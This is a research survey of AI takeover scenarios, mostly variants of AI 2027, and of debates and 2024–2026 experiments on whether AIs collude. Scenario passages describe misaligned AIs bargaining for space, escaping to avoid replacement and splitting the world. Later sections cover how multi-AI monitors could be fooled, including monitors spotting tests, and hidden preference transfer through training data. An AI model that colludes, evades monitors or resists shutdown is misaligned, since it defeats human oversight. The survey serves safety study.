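The following calculation, which is not Veld's, shows what Elara-3 would have to value for the deal to be a good one. Suppose that Elara-3 has a 90% chance of winning a war and getting all of space, and a 10% chance of getting nothing. Suppose too that the war does no other harm, and that Elara-3 values a share x of space at

xᵏ.

If k is 1, twice as much space is worth twice as much. A smaller k means that extra space adds less and less. Fighting is worth 0.9, so Elara-3 prefers the deal only if

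0.25ᵏ > 0.9,

which requires k to be below about 0.08. An AI with so low a k would think that 1% of space was about 70% as good as all of it. With k at 0.5, which is already quite cautious, Elara-3 would fight for anything less than 81%.

Even if Elara-3 were that cautious, it shouldn't have accepted the first offer. If Agent-4 and Deep-2 value space in proportion to its size, they would gain from any joint share above the 10% they expected from a war. Elara-3 could have offered them 20%. Nash's bargaining rule would leave Elara-3 with only 25% if k were about 0.026.

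Veld's explanation is that Elara-3 is risk-averse, like the humans it represents, and also wants to avoid the death and destruction of a war. To include the harm from war, let e be the fraction of everything Elara-3 values that is on Earth. The rest is in space, and this time Elara-3 values space in proportion to its size. The deal gives it Earth and a quarter of space. If it wins a war, it gets all of space, but the fighting destroys a fraction d of what it values on Earth. If it loses, it again gets nothing. The deal is better if

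e + 0.25(1 − e) > 0.9 × [e(1 − d) + (1 − e)],

which is the same as

e > 0.65 / (0.75 + 0.9d).

| Part of Earth's value that a victorious war destroys | Share of all value that has to be on Earth |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Half | 54% |
| All | 39% |

If a war would destroy half of what matters on Earth, the deal makes sense only if Earth is worth at least slightly more than the rest of the universe put together. Many people would probably agree that it is, since everyone they know lives there, but an AI that judged resources by quantity would not, because Earth is a tiny part of what it could reach. The deal therefore makes sense if war would be terrible and Elara-3 cares far more about Earth than about distant galaxies. Someone who cared about the people who might one day live in those galaxies could reasonably think Elara-3 had given away too much.

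Elara-3 might also have tried to divide its opponents. If it had offered Deep-2 60% of space in return for abandoning Agent-4 and kept the other 40%, both would have received more than they do in the story. This would have been dangerous, because Agent-4 would have had weapons and nothing to lose by using them. Veld doesn't discuss such an offer, but under almost any division among three parties, two of them could get more by excluding the third.

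### Keeping the treaty until the chips arrive

The deal has a serious weakness at first because Consensus-1 can't enforce anything until there are enough treaty-compliant chips, which will take nearly a year. Until then, any of the three AIs could gain from a breakthrough. Elara-3 might become superintelligent and easily defeat the others, or Agent-4 and Deep-2 might develop decisive weapons.

Governments deal with this by stopping AI research. On 1 January 2028 they shut down roughly 90% of the world's AI computing power. They also cut the fast cables between the remaining chips so nobody can use them for training. These measures are crude, but inspectors can check them just by looking. The pause also protects the weaker AIs from the commitment problem, since Elara-3 would have less reason to honour the deal as it grew stronger. In return, the US monitors laboratories closely to stop Agent-4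 from making more biological weapons.

The economic cost is high. Before the shutdown, only 13% of AI computing power served users outside the AI companies. Even if every chip still running served these users, they would have only about three quarters of their previous capacity. AI companies limit use of their products and withdraw the most expensive models. Some people fear an economic collapse and want to leave the treaty, but the AIs in every country advise against it.

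Hidden chips are probably a greater danger. Intelligence agencies hope that undeclared computers make up less than 5% of all computing power. But only about 10% is running legally, so the hidden computers could have up to half as much power as the legal ones. They would also be the only ones that could train new AIs. If research speed is proportional to computing power, four months of secret work with 5% of the chips equals about six days of research at full speed. With the roughly 50-fold speedup that Agent-4 first achieves in *AI 2027*, that is about ten months of ordinary progress. That could be enough to make one AI doubt the others, even if it might not win a war.

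By spring, inspectors can use devices on the servers to verify that nobody is training an AI, so companies can reconnect their chips. The first treaty-compliant chips also arrive. By the end of 2028, Consensus-1 runs on most of the world's AI chips, and a speed limit replaces the ban on research. Veld notes that the early measures work only because people had invested in them beforehand.

A reader asked why other countries would sign, since they would surely wonder why America was giving up its advantage. Veld agreed that they would be suspicious, but thought they would sign because the alternatives were war or American domination, and because every AI would be urging them to. This may well persuade the governments, but it means almost nobody is judging the treaty independently. In the following decades, the Chinese government and other authoritarian regimes fall, and discover too late that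 their AIs had betrayed them.

Veld also considers it plausible that the treaty fails and a world war follows. Veld found it hard to say which outcome was more likely and chose peace largely because it was easier to model, so the happy ending is weak evidence that such a deal would last. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland defends detailed scenarios in general, arguing that working through a specific hypothesis can be valuable even if it is unlikely. In Luisa Rodriguez's summary of another podcast interview, Kokotajlo gives odds of roughly 25–30% that humanity achieves a good future with international coordination and hardware that verifies AI agreements. That future also has people deciding democratically what values superintelligent AIs should have, so the odds don't apply to Veld's ending.

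### What Veld and Kokotajlo took from it

Veld drew four main lessons. One is that a close race has mixed effects. Companies feel more pressure to neglect safety, but they also release powerful models earlier to earn money, which makes the public and the government more alert. More companies also produce a greater variety of AIs. If three companies each had an independent 30% chance of building an aligned AI, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 66%, but the chance that at least one failed would be 97%. In practice the chances would not be independent, because companies copy each other's methods and sometimes steal each other's models.

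Another lesson is that aligned and misaligned AIs have different advantages. An aligned AI can tell the truth about itself, which is easier to keep consistent than a lie, and humans who recognise that it is aligned will support it. A misaligned AI can break laws, cause harm and act without asking permission. In the story, Agent-4 helps criminals and then offers to help governments that are struggling with crime. Elara-3 wouldn't do this, or would at least ask first. Veld expected that Agent-4 and Deep-2 would have won if Elara-3 had overtaken them later.

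Veld also thinks an AI's properties tend to carry over to its successors. Elara-2 is honest about its behaviour, so its developers notice when its alignment starts to drift and can correct it. This makes an honest Elara-3 more likely. Governments that take advice from Elara-3 make better decisions, while those that listen to Agent-4 or Deep-2 make steadily worse ones.

The last lesson is that AIs can often gain from cooperating but need commitments that the others can believe. Veld tried one ending without Consensus-1 and another in which it served many nations' interests, but had problems with both, so the scenario returned to something close to the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. Veld didn't know whether this revealed something about the world or only a lack of imagination. The similarity shouldn't count as independent support for *AI 2027*, since Veld took the idea of Consensus-1 from it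 and worked with its authors.

Kokotajlo liked the scenario and, in response, conceded a flaw in *AI 2027*. In its slowdown ending, Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" when humans decide to shut it down. Kokotajlo now thought it would probably find a way to resist, perhaps by escaping. He also hadn't previously thought carefully about what two misaligned AIs would do if one came into the other's possession. He suggested that America might instead have kept racing and won everything, or that the crisis might have led to a third world war.

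His concession weakens the part of the slowdown ending where humans regain control. If Agent-4 escapes, the Americans have to deal with it as well as with DeepCent's AI, so the deal involves three AIs instead of two. By Veld's numbers, humans and their allies would then get a quarter of space, whereas the American side gets most of it in *AI 2027*.

One reader thought the public would forget four hospital deaths within days, and guessed that it would take about 10,000 deaths to change policy. Veld replied that the scenario was one possible path, and that an inadequate response was also quite likely. Another reader doubted that Elara-3 would be so well aligned, and Veld acknowledged being more optimistic about alignment than most of the AI Futures Project. If Elara-3 had been misaligned, nobody in the negotiations would have had any reason to ask for Earth on humanity's behalf.

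A more basic objection was that the scenario never shows how a misaligned AI comes to want power. The reader wrote that existing models fail by being sloppy or repeating a bad approach, which doesn't suggest a secret agenda. Veld argued elsewhere in the discussion that even slightly different goals would give a superintelligence reasons to avoid shutdown and gather resources. That explains why an AI with long-term goals would seek power, but not why training would produce such an AI. The scenario assumes that Agent-4 has developed those goals by September.

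### When escaped AIs multiply

Alvin Ånestrand's *Rogue Replication Timeline* (2025) is an earlier variation on *AI 2027*. In it, AIs that copy themselves without human control start to spread in mid-2026, after a company releases a capable model that anyone can download. By November 2026, about 100,000 copies are running. About 70% try to earn money, 20% wage cyberwarfare for governments, 7% have various other goals, and 3% aim to cause destruction.

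Agent-2 escapes in early 2027 and soon replaces most of the weaker models. Rogue copies number about a million by April and 1.7 million by the middle of the year. One reader expected the copies to try harder to win human followers. Ånestrand agreed that some might, but had concluded that their numbers would peak at a few million because Agent-2 needs so much computing power.

Most of these AIs share the same weights, but they are not one agent. A copy that earns money for its owner has no interest in helping another attack a power station. The American and Chinese governments both have Agent-2, and both use AIs in cyberwarfare against each other. Veld's rival governments are in a similar situation, but with the opposite result. The stories differ mainly in where the AIs' goals come from. Agent-2's copies mostly do what somebody told them to do, whereas Agent-4 has its own long-term goals,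 which stay the same no matter who runs it. If a real Agent-4 fell somewhere in between, some of its copies would probably cooperate across borders and others would serve their hosts.

Agent-4 escapes in October 2027, when it learns that OpenBrain plans to replace it with a safer model. Before writing this part, Ånestrand compared four earlier stories of escaped AIs in *What if Agent-4 breaks out*. The AI hides in some of them and phones the US president with demands in another. Ånestrand expected Agent-4 to keep a low profile while it built Agent-5, so that governments wouldn't shut down the world's chips. OpenBrain would probably use modified copies of Agent-4 to hunt the escaped ones. If that worked, Agent-4 would have split into opposing sides, which Veld's assumption about its goals rules out.

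In the *Rogue Replication Timeline*, the escape frightens the United States and China into building an aligned Consensus-1 together, with secure hardware that denies computing power to rogue AIs. Agent-5 has fewer resources than the two countries, but a war could destroy both sides, so it accepts territory in space. The two countries share power more evenly than in *AI 2027*. The governments develop this Consensus-1 and Agent-5 has to negotiate with them from outside, so it is not a joint successor of rival AIs. Agent-5 also has no ally like Deep-2 inside a major power, so it has less leverage to ask for three quarters of the universe.

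## Many separate AIs as a safeguard, 2022 to 2026

Many safety proposals rely on one AI to check another, so it matters for policy whether AIs with different goals tend to join forces. A company might have a rival's model review its own model's code, or a government might stop any one company from pulling far ahead. These measures would not work if the AIs would readily make a deal with each other. Paul Christiano noted in 2015 that people had dismissed otherwise promising ways to control AI because they worried about collusion, meaning secret cooperation between AIs against the people who use them.

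### Drexler's case that AIs need not collude

The engineer Eric Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology, thought people had dismissed these methods too quickly. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that people could get trustworthy answers from a group of superintelligent AIs without trusting any one of them. He had discussed the idea with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky around 1990, and in 2022 he presented it to other AI safety researchers, who argued about it at length.

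Drexler envisions AIs that answer questions. Someone who needs a design asks several AIs for proposals and asks others to find faults in the proposals. Each AI gets only the information its task requires, can communicate with only a few others, and doesn't remember earlier tasks. This setup reverses each of the conditions that make collusion easiest. Those conditions are that there are few AIs, they are alike, they can talk freely, they deal with each other repeatedly, their plot can succeed despite a few defectors, and they all know that this is their situation.

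People can also use methods that don't work on human suspects. They can deny the AIs a shared clock, which makes it hard to time a joint action. They can save a copy of an AI and run it repeatedly with slightly different questions, so a lie that works once may fail on a later run.

Suppose that each critic has a 20% chance of reporting a hidden flaw. If ten critics decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is

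1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%.

If the ten are copies that always make the same choice, the chance is still 20%, so Drexler recommends treating copies as a single source. More critics also produce more false alarms. If each wrongly objects to 5% of good designs, ten independent critics will object to about 40% of them. Somebody then has to tell the true reports from the false ones, which people can no longer do in Christiano's second story.

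Several readers doubted that real AIs would meet Drexler's conditions. Language models learn from much the same text, so they know a lot about each other's world. Companies will want to run them on the open internet, where their communication is hard to limit. Another reader pointed out that dictators keep their inner circles small because a plotter can more easily find enough allies in a large one. Adding AIs makes a plot harder only if the plot needs nearly all of them.

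Drexler answered that he only meant to refute the claim that superintelligent AIs will always collude, and that one workable design is enough to do that. His logic is sound, but people's safety depends on the designs that companies choose. An AI with a long memory and unrestricted access to the internet is more useful for many jobs, but also better able to collude.

In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), Drexler extends the idea from answers to actions. AIs would compete to propose plans, people would choose among the plans with AI advice, specialised AIs would carry out small steps, and others would monitor budgets and deadlines. He concludes that people can use very advanced AI safely without a breakthrough in alignment.

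### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky answered that it takes some hubris to expect people to turn 20 much smarter entities against each other when those entities would all do better by cooperating. Each AI could work out how the others probably think, and cooperate with those that seemed likely to cooperate in return. Humans would be left out because they can't predict the AIs' thinking well enough. Yudkowsky added that if humans could, they wouldn't need several AIs, because they could negotiate safely with one.

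AIs don't need similar goals to plot together against humanity. Suppose that each of two AIs values controlling the universe at 1 and every other outcome at 0. Each expects 0.5 if they defeat humanity together and toss a coin for control, and 0 if people shut them both down, so both prefer the plot.

The plot loses its appeal only if their goals are exact opposites. Each AI then values its own control at 1, its rival's control at −1 and a shutdown at 0. The coin toss is worth

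0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0,

which is no better than being shut down. Yudkowsky agreed that at least one of two such AIs might defect, but thought that giving AIs precisely opposite goals would take far more control over their goals than anyone has.

One critic argued that an AI might gain more by helping people than by joining other AIs against them. The critic also objected that any such alliance would be temporary, but this is a weaker point because a temporary alliance is enough to defeat humanity.

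An AI is more likely to inform on a takeover plot when there are many plotters, because a smaller reward could persuade it. If two AIs have a 90% chance of success and would share the universe equally, each expects 45% of it, but with 20 AIs each expects only 4.5%. People are unlikely to promise an AI even 4.5% of the universe, but an AI with modest goals might accept far less. It would have to believe the promise, though, and the other AIs might recognise a likely informer and leave it out of the plot.

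Another researcher took a position between the two, finding Drexler convincing about large, carefully designed groups. But this researcher thought two superintelligent AIs in an unrestricted debate would almost certainly collude. It helps to give AIs jobs in which dishonesty can do little harm, such as suggesting where a program should look first for a solution while ordinary software checks every answer. A bad suggestion slows the search but can't make a wrong answer pass.

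Others hoped that some of the AIs would be partly aligned. If one wanted to preserve humans but remove their pleasure, and another wanted to preserve them and increase it, they might compromise by preserving humans as they are. Their shared goals could make them more reliable allies than AIs that agree on nothing. This depends on having several partly aligned AIs, whereas in Veld's scenario the aligned AI, Elara-3, faces two misaligned rivals alone.

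Yudkowsky accepted that weaker AIs might fail to cooperate, but asked what people could do with them before someone built stronger ones, perhaps six months later. Drexler would use them to plan and build defences on a huge scale, so that a hostile AI could do little. Yudkowsky preferred an AI that worked on one engineering problem and never thought about other minds, because AIs that watch each other have to learn a lot about deception and could use that knowledge against people.

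### A race to one AI could start a war

*Welcome New Players*, a book chapter from Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technologies, gives a different reason to want many AIs. A nuclear-armed country has a reason to attack first if it believes that a rival's AI will soon be able to take over the world. The belief creates this danger even if such an AI is impossible.

The more a country would lose by attacking, the more likely it must think a takeover is before an attack makes sense. Suppose that a country would lose everything in a takeover, and that an attack would certainly prevent the takeover but destroy a fraction *c* of what the country has. Attacking is worthwhile if the country thinks the chance of a takeover is greater than *c*. A nuclear war that destroyed 80% of the country would make sense only if the country thought the chance was above 80%. Sabotage that led to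 the loss of 1% would make sense at any chance above 1%, though it could escalate into something worse.

The chapter's alternative is a system of checks and balances like the one in the US Constitution, in which AIs with limited powers pursue conflicting goals. Each AI would be a small player that gains from working with the others, so it would want to preserve the rules that make cooperation possible. But an AI that could manage alone would no longer have this reason to preserve them, and a merger could turn many small players into a single large one. The chapter also warns that AIs can already pass hidden messages to each other, and that they lack the shame and visible emotion that limit human dishonesty.

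A merger might reduce the risk of a first strike between the countries whose AIs merged. If America and China both expected a share of what a joint successor such as Consensus-1 would control, neither would have much reason to bomb it. Countries without a share would face the single dominant AI that the Foresight Institute chapter warns about.

### Plan A

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* as a forecast. In July 2026, the same group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, which presents its recommendation, Plan A. The group doesn't expect governments to adopt the plan, but tries to predict what would happen if they did. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

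In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander (2026) explains how the two countries could keep such a deal without trusting each other. They take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace existing chips through customer records, and move them all to data centres that both sides can inspect. The group estimates that this would find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AIs rapidly build better AIs. The countries raise a shared limit on AI capabilities together, then pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts. They use the pause to work on alignment, and can extend it if the problem remains unsolved.

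Companies also have to publish how they train their AIs and what they do in their research data centres, though customers' conversations stay private. This openness and the slower pace let dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Kokotajlo says the main purpose of having many companies is to stop a few people from controlling nearly all the AIs. He doesn't think having many companies is enough, since a dozen chief executives and three presidents could still form an oligarchy. Publishing the training methods would let outsiders check whether an AI was secretly loyal to its maker.

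Under Plan A, if the deal between America and China breaks down, each side can destroy the computing power the other has built since signing it. The aim is to return both governments to where they started. America might put its new data centres in Mongolia and China might put its own in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's without killing anyone or attacking the other's homeland. Governments enforce this deal, whereas in *AI 2027* an AI enforces the treaty and nobody can reverse it.

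### Could Plan A's AIs collude?

Plan A assumes that its AIs may be misaligned, and concedes that those of the 2030s would steer the world in a different direction if they could. Kokotajlo wants several AIs, trained by different companies, to monitor every AI at work. Other AIs would practise getting past the monitors, and people would fix the weaknesses this reveals.

Alexander describes further protections that would still work even if some monitors were dishonest. The AIs reason in text that people can read, and the monitors pass anything suspicious to humans. The data centres' connections are so slow that copying an AI's weights out would take decades. Alexander doesn't think these protections would contain a superintelligence, which is why the plan calls for a pause before anyone builds one. Kokotajlo likewise limits his confidence to human-level AIs and tasks, because a human expert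 can still judge whether an AI has behaved correctly.

Drexler's conditions give a way to compare these arrangements with the alliance and merger in *AI 2027*.

| Condition that makes collusion harder | *AI 2027*, race ending | Plan A, before superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Many AIs would have to take part | Two AIs | AIs from dozens of companies |
| The AIs differ | Somewhat different goals | Different makers, but public training methods |
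| The AIs can't talk freely | They negotiate in secret | Monitors watch them, and people can read their reasoning |
| The AIs know little about each other | DeepCent-2 works out what Agent-5 is doing | They could learn a lot from published research |
| People can judge a report | Officials rely on Agent-5 for advice | Human experts can still check the work |

Plan A does better on most of these, but its openness has a drawback. If every company can read how the leader trains its AIs, many will copy the leader, and their AIs may end up with the same hidden flaws. Monitors from ten companies could then behave more like copies of one AI than like independent critics. Openness also helps researchers find such flaws, so the overall effect is uncertain. Governments could preserve some variety by requiring monitors to come from companies that use different data and methods.

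Practice attacks have a limitation too. They show whether a monitor can catch an AI that misbehaves, but a monitor that wanted to collude could catch every practice attack and ignore a real one. The tests therefore have to look real. If a monitor can't tell the difference and lets 10% of plots through, its chance of passing 50 independent tests is

0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5%.

If an AI can always recognise a test, it will pass all 50. It is more likely to recognise a test if it knows how its testers work, which is another reason to keep some details of the tests secret.

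Plan A also gives AIs an alternative to plotting. If an AI escapes or makes progress towards escaping, people prepare to trade with it instead of treating it purely as an enemy. This could make helping humans more attractive than joining other AIs, but rewarding escape might also encourage it.

The plan eventually allows AIs to make deals with one another. Alexander expects that, near the end of the scenario, each country will give its AIs its own values or leave the choice to companies and individuals. The AIs will then settle conflicts through economic bargaining that humans can't follow. This resembles the secret deals in *AI 2027*, but people allow it only once they are confident that the AIs are aligned. If several of the AIs were misaligned after all, they could use the bargaining to make other agreements.

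### Objections to the plan

According to Kokotajlo, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects the plan to fail earlier. It thinks people would approve AIs that only seemed aligned, and would never get the honest human-level researchers that the rest of the plan needs. Mutual monitoring has the same problem, because people might trust monitors that were all misleading them. Kokotajlo thinks alignment is probably solvable if governments carry out Plan A very well, but doesn't expect anyone to solve it in time. He and his co-authors give the plan, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening, and he cites about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does.

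*Total research transparency would be nice* (2026), a blog post on the proposal, treats Plan A as an arms control deal that gives both countries the time they need to become confident in their AIs. One reader of the AI Futures Project announcement wanted far less openness. The reader argued that if researchers publish freely, somebody may discover how to build a superhuman AI on modest hardware, and inspecting large data centres won't prevent that. A defender replied that the plan also tries to slow such discoveries. The objection matters for collusion because nobody would be monitoring an AI outside the inspected data centres, and it could become an ally of the monitored AIs.

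*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) questions whether Plan A would achieve its own goals. In a discussion of the post, a defender of the plan argued that surveillance would be a greater danger under most of the alternatives, because Plan A has more leading companies, more countries with advanced AI and more public scrutiny. This is a good argument about human abuses of power, but it applies less to the AIs, since AIs with different owners may still have the same goals.

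Another critic complained that the AIs in Plan A are constantly judged while the humans hardly ever are, and proposed a published standard by which an AI could earn trust. Such a standard might make a promise to an informer easier to believe.

### What each side has to assume

Yudkowsky's reply holds only if the AIs can predict each other well enough to rely on a bargain they can't openly discuss. Human-level AIs may be unable to do this, though superintelligent ones may find it easy. Plan A can therefore accept much of his argument and still use many AIs as a safeguard in the 2030s, as long as people can tell when the AIs are becoming too capable. Drexler makes the bolder claim that the right design would work even for superintelligent AIs. That would require limits on memory and communication that hold against AIs much smarter than the people who set those limits.

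The safeguard can work if just one well-placed AI is honest, or expects to gain more by informing on the plot than by taking part in it, so the AIs don't have to be enemies. Yudkowsky has to assume that no such AI exists, or that the plotters can recognise it and work around it. Adding companies makes an honest AI more likely only to the extent that the companies train their AIs differently.

Someone also has to understand the honest AI's report and be able to act on it. Drexler and the AI Futures Project assume that companies will accept slower and less convenient AIs to keep this possible. Under Plan A, governments force companies to do so. Without a treaty, a company that gave its AIs more memory and freedom could overtake the others, and there might soon be no equally capable AIs to watch its AI.

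## Experiments on cooperation between AI systems, 2024 to 2026

Drexler and Yudkowsky disagreed about how AIs smarter than people would treat each other, and nobody can test that yet. Researchers have tested existing models on much simpler versions of what the scenarios assume. They have studied whether AIs can make deals they can check, whether one AI can pass its values to another, and whether a group of AIs acts as a single agent.

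Results on existing models only partly carry over to far more capable AIs. A more capable AI can probably do anything a language model can already do, such as keep to an enforceable contract, but it may also succeed where existing models fail. The experiments also provide little evidence about motives, because researchers usually tell the models what to aim for, while the misaligned AIs in takeover scenarios have goals of their own.

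### Programs that read each other

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, two AIs attack each other and get 20 each, although they would get 50 each if both waited. An AI that attacks alone gets 51 and leaves the other with 10.

The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz found a way out of this dilemma. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, let each player submit a computer program that makes the choice, and let each program read the other. Suppose A and B both submit this one:

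*If the other program is identical to this one, wait. Otherwise, attack.*

The programs match, so both AIs wait and get 50. If B submits anything else, A's program attacks and B gets at most 20. Neither AI can gain by changing only its own program, which makes the pair a program equilibrium. Each program responds to the other's code before either acts, so the AIs don't need anyone to punish a broken promise.

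The agreement is fragile, since one extra space in B's program would make A attack. Reading each other's code helps the AIs commit to a deal, but they still have to bargain over which one. Tennenholtz proved that programs of this type can support any outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself, which is 20 here. For example, the shared program could have A attack 70% of the time and B always wait. A would then get 50.7 on average and B would get 22, and B still couldn't do better by submitting a different program.

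Later programs can cooperate without being identical. In 2022, Andrew Critch and colleagues studied a program that looks for a proof, up to a fixed length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. Two copies of this program cooperate if the length limit is high enough, even though each copy's decision depends on the other's. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, put this theory into a form that a computer can check. They also studied programs with only partial information about each other, and found that more information led to more cooperation.

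These are short programs, and proving anything about a network with billions of weights is much harder. The approach would suit *AI 2027*'s Agent-5 better, because Agent-4 builds it largely from readable code. Each AI would also have to know that the code it had read was the code actually running. Verifying this is one purpose of treaty-compliant chips.

Language models can already read simple programs of this kind fairly well. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models 239 programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84% of the time when they scrambled all the names.

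They then had copies of another model, Kimi K2, write programs that played against each other and revise them over ten rounds. Some copies had instructions to deceive, but they didn't score much higher than their opponents.

An AI that misjudged one program in eight could not safely rely on its judgment of programs in a treaty. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes, but the test was also easier than the task in the scenarios. The 239 programs came from a public library, and the people who wrote them had no reason to hide what the code did. DeepCent-2 would have to find flaws that a more capable AI had hidden on purpose.

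### Deals between language models

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several ways to make cooperation worthwhile. They tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, in four games where everyone gains from cooperation but each player is tempted to defect. They told each model to maximise its own points. Without any of these ways to encourage cooperation, all the models except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time.

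In one version, the models proposed designs for a mediator and voted on them. Each model could then let the winning mediator act for it, knowing in advance what the mediator would do in every case. In another version, the models voted on contracts that required players to pay each other depending on what each did. The table shows what share of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved. The last column shows an estimate of what would happen if users kept switching to the best-scoring models.

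| Arrangement | Share of the gain | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Players change partners but see their records | 23–32% | Not measured |
| Same players meet repeatedly | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

The mediator is the closest of these to a joint successor such as Consensus-1, since the players design it together and then let it decide for them. The results suggest that self-interested AIs will use such a device when they have one. But in the experiments, the software guaranteed that the mediator followed its published plan and that players paid what they owed, whereas the AIs in the takeover scenarios have to create that guarantee themselves.

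Promises without a guarantee are much less reliable. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had pairs of models cross a board of coloured squares. Each player had plenty of chips of one colour but needed the other colour for some squares, so the players could promise to use their chips for each other's moves. On average, models failed to keep 32% of these promises, with rates ranging from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B. Some of these failures were not betrayals, because the player had run out of chips.

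Every model in this experiment played against a copy of itself, so when Qwen-3-30B broke nearly all its promises, it broke them to an AI with identical weights. However, each copy had instructions to maximise its own score.

When the players could negotiate a contract that ran as code, their joint score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with a coded contract and 46% with a contract in ordinary language. Players with ordinary-language contracts often refused further trades because they thought the contract already covered what they needed. A treaty enforcer that has to interpret vague terms could cause similar misunderstandings, although a superintelligent AI should be better at noticing them.

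Some broken agreements are probably errors. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), agents negotiated how to divide a limited supply, and they claimed more than existed in 15.7% of rounds. An AI judge found that they had abandoned an agreement in 41.7% of those rounds, or about 6.5% of all rounds. Some agents proposed a plan, had it accepted and then chose something more profitable. The paper suggests that they failed to connect their earlier words with the amounts they later entered. More capable AIs should make this mistake less often but might also break promises more deliberately.

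Greater ability seems to help models find good deals. In the simulated supply-chain negotiations of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), more capable models achieved more of the possible gains and more reliably avoided contracts that left them worse off. But *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports that models don't exploit private information as game theory predicts. Private information is one of the two main reasons Fearon gives for why rational states fight. If AIs become better at exploiting it, some agreements may become harder for them to reach.

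### Passing on a preference

Gatlen doubted that AIs could transfer their values accurately in a short time. Some preferences do pass between models, even through data that seems to have nothing to do with them. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect and described it in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, explain the basic procedure:

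1. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
2. They discard every answer that contains anything except properly formatted numbers.
3. They train a "student" model on the remaining lists, without mentioning cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it often answers "cat".

Cloud and colleagues found that training a student model on numbers produced by a teacher model made the student more like the teacher in other ways when both came from the same base model, but largely failed to do so when they didn't. Their explanation is that learning to produce the teacher's numbers changes the student's weights slightly. If both models started with the same weights, these changes also tend to move the student toward the teacher's other traits. In a network with different weights, training on the same numbers can lead to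 quite different changes.

Later experiments found that a shared base helps a great deal but isn't essential. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small Pythia models whose starting weights and order of training data they could compare. They counted how often a student favoured the chosen animal more than every control student did. The control students were trained on numbers from an unbiased model.

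| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |

The gap is also large for bigger models. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model instructed to love cats wrote a million number sequences. After training on these, a Qwen student named cats in 57–80% of its answers, while a Llama student did so in only a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training.

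More data can partly make up for the difference between teacher and student models. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026), researchers told a Qwen teacher to identify as another model, such as GPT, then removed that model's name from the teacher's output and trained a Gemma student on it. The student came to rank the teacher's assigned identity first for all five identities they tried.

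A model can also pass on a preference by grading another model's work. In one experiment in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), students moved in the direction their judge's scores favoured in all eight runs when the judge was the same model as the student, and in three of eight when the judge came from another model family. The AIs in the scenarios help train their successors, so they could influence their successors through scores as well as data.

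It is less clear how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they retrained all of a model's weights instead of adding a small set of adjustable ones, and that it usually weakened or disappeared when they changed the model's standing instructions. But Tang and colleagues did transfer a preference when they retrained all the weights of a small Pythia model, so the effect may depend on the model and the training settings.

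In the AI Futures Project scenario, Agent-4 and Deep-1 both descend from Agent-2, so a hidden preference would pass between them more easily than between unrelated AIs. Their later training might weaken this effect without removing it. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) compares two versions of the OLMo 3 model, one trained mainly to follow instructions and the other to reason at length. The internal pattern behind a preference in one version helped predict the numbers that the other wrote under the same preference. This did not happen between models from different families.

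Hidden signals in training data could threaten a merger more than they help one. Two AIs that build a joint successor would each want it to have only the values they agreed on. If the successor started from one parent's weights, hidden signals in that parent's data would probably affect it more than signals in the other's, so unrelated AIs might do better to start from new weights. Balcells Obeso and colleagues (October 2026) showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned, so the AIs could not rely on inspecting the data alone.

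A fondness for cats is also far simpler than a goal such as making the world safe for Agent-4. These experiments show that a preference can pass from one model to another by accident, but the AIs in the takeover scenarios need to transfer a complicated goal deliberately and check the result. Future AIs may have much better methods for this, but the experiments provide little evidence about whether they will.

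### Teams with one model

*AI 2027* assumes that hundreds of thousands of copies of Agent-4 work as a single agent. Copies of existing models don't automatically do this, even when they have the same task. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost under $1,000 per patient, which was impossible with the data they had.

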